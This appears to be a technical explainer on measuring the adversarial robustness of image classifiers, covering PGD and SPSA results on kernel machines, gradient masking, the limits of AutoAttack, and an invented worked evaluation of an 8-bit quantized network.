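f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures the similarity between two images, which falls as the distance between them grows. The Laplacian kernel falls exponentially with distance, and the Gaussian kernel falls exponentially with squared distance. A random feature classifier approximates this sum with a large number of random waves, without comparing each new image with the whole training set.

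The study ran PGD and SPSA on several kinds of kernel machine. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, on KMNIST, a set of small images of handwritten Japanese characters:

| model | unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | PGD, 40/255 | SPSA, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 92.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 13.5 | 61.4 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.5 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 | 69.2 |
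| Gaussian support vector machine | 93.1 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 3.9 | 58.9 |
| Laplacian random features | 89.4 | 84.6 | 30.1 | 71.2 | 8.1 |

SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model family except the Laplacian random feature classifiers, where it was far stronger. The study concludes that those classifiers mask their gradients and the other models do not.

The first conclusion is well supported, because the attacks had the same limit and the same loss, and a gap of 54 points at 8/255 is too large for chance. The study also gives a plausible cause. The waves in a Laplacian random feature classifier have frequencies drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely high values much more often than a Gaussian does. A very high-frequency wave has a steep slope that reverses within a tiny distance, so the exact gradient mostly describes ripples. SPSA measures change over a longer distance, where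 many of the ripples average out.

The second conclusion is much less secure, because the SPSA attack was so weak. It averaged 16 directions per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. For a 784-pixel image, an estimate from 16 directions has a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. At 40/255, SPSA missed adversarial examples that PGD found for at least 48 per cent of the images in each of the first three rows, so it could easily also have missed examples that PGD did not find.

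PGD and SPSA both also used cross-entropy loss. If the model was so confident that this loss was flat, both attacks would have failed for that reason. Running SPSA with the margin loss would have tested for this.

The settings would suit a quantized device even less. The study set the probe size to half the perturbation limit but capped it at 0.001, so the probe was about a quarter of a pixel level for every limit of 1/255 or more. A system that accepts only whole levels would round away changes that small.

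### What the standard attack suites include

Many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs little tuning. According to Sriramanan and colleagues, it has four parts:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to its progress.
- AutoPGD with the difference of logits ratio, a form of the margin loss that stays the same when all the logits grow by the same factor.
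- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest successful change by treating the network as linear at each step.
- Square Attack, which uses only scores.

The suite therefore includes a check for gradient masking. If Square Attack succeeds on images where the other three attacks failed, the evaluator should suspect masking.

AutoAttack is poorly suited to a network without gradients. When every input slope is zero, both versions of AutoPGD stay at their starting points and FAB has no slope to use to locate the decision boundary. The result depends almost entirely on Square Attack, which can stall if the device rounds the scores it returns, and the suite has no label-only attack to use instead. Carlini and colleagues warn against counting several nearly identical attacks as a diverse evaluation. The three gradient-based attacks differ on ordinary networks, but here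 they all fail for the same reason.

The suite is much more useful if the evaluator can simulate the rounding and add a straight-through estimator. The ratio loss also helps with one-bit networks, whose large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did in Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments.

Newer gradient attacks still need a usable gradient. Sriramanan and colleagues' attack came within 0.8 percentage points of the full AutoAttack suite on 12 adversarially trained networks, and a stronger version targets the five most likely wrong classes in turn. But their loss uses probabilities, so its gradient could vanish on a very confident one-bit network, much as the cross-entropy gradient does.

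An evaluation that mentions AutoAttack may also have used only part of it. The kernel-machine study used AutoPGD with cross-entropy and left out the other three attacks. For a quantized network, leaving out Square Attack would matter most, because it is the only one of the four attacks that can work without a gradient.

### An invented evaluation of an 8-bit network

Suppose a manufacturer tests an 8-bit image classifier that accepts whole pixel levels and returns scores rounded to 8 bits. It classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the perturbation limit is 8/255. The evaluator runs three attacks:

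- ZOO with a probe size of 0.0001 succeeds on no images.
- PGD takes 20 steps with cross-entropy on a simulated copy of the network, using a straight-through estimator. The resulting examples fool the device on 350 images.
- SPSA queries the device itself for 100 steps, with 64 directions per step, probes of two pixel levels and the margin loss. It succeeds on 420 images.

ZOO leaves 87 per cent accuracy, but only because the device rounds its probes back to the original image. That result should carry no weight. The other two attacks overlap as follows:

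| | SPSA succeeds | SPSA fails |
|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 310 | 40 |
| PGD fails | 110 | 410 |

Adversarial accuracy is 52 per cent under PGD alone and 45 per cent under SPSA alone. Counting only the images that withstood both attacks gives 41 per cent, the highest figure the manufacturer could honestly report for these images.

For 150 images, one attack succeeded and the other failed. SPSA succeeded on 110 of these and PGD on 40. If the attacks were equally strong, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million tries, so the difference is not due to chance. PGD missed adversarial examples for the 110 images where only SPSA succeeded, but the cause could be the straight-through estimator, the cross-entropy loss or the small number of steps.

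SPSA also found adversarial examples for 310 of the 350 images that PGD had broken, or 89 per cent. This shows that SPSA works on the device, but its success rate across all vulnerable images may be lower, because the images that PGD broke were probably easier than average.

Four further attacks would help to settle the matter:

| further attack | what it tests |
|---|---|
| PGD with the margin loss, 200 steps and ten random starts | whether the first PGD attack was badly tuned |
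| AutoAttack on the 32-bit original, with the examples transferred to the device | whether a nearly identical network with a sound gradient reveals more |
| SPSA with 640 directions per step | whether the first SPSA attack ran out of queries |
| HopSkipJump with probes of at least one pixel level | whether rounded scores hid adversarial examples |

If the retuned PGD attack left only 50 images correctly classified, the estimator's gradient would be good enough, and the problem would have been the first attack's tuning. If it still left about 520, the evaluator should suspect the estimator and try a different replacement for the rounding. The transfer test is likely to be especially informative at 8 bits, where AutoAttack examples transferred well in Costa and Pinto's experiments.

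If instead all four attacks ran to convergence and about 400 images survived all of them, the evaluator would have fairly good evidence that most of those images have no adversarial example within the limit. Only a proof could establish this for a particular image, and the integer-programming methods that provide proofs are still too slow for most networks of this size.
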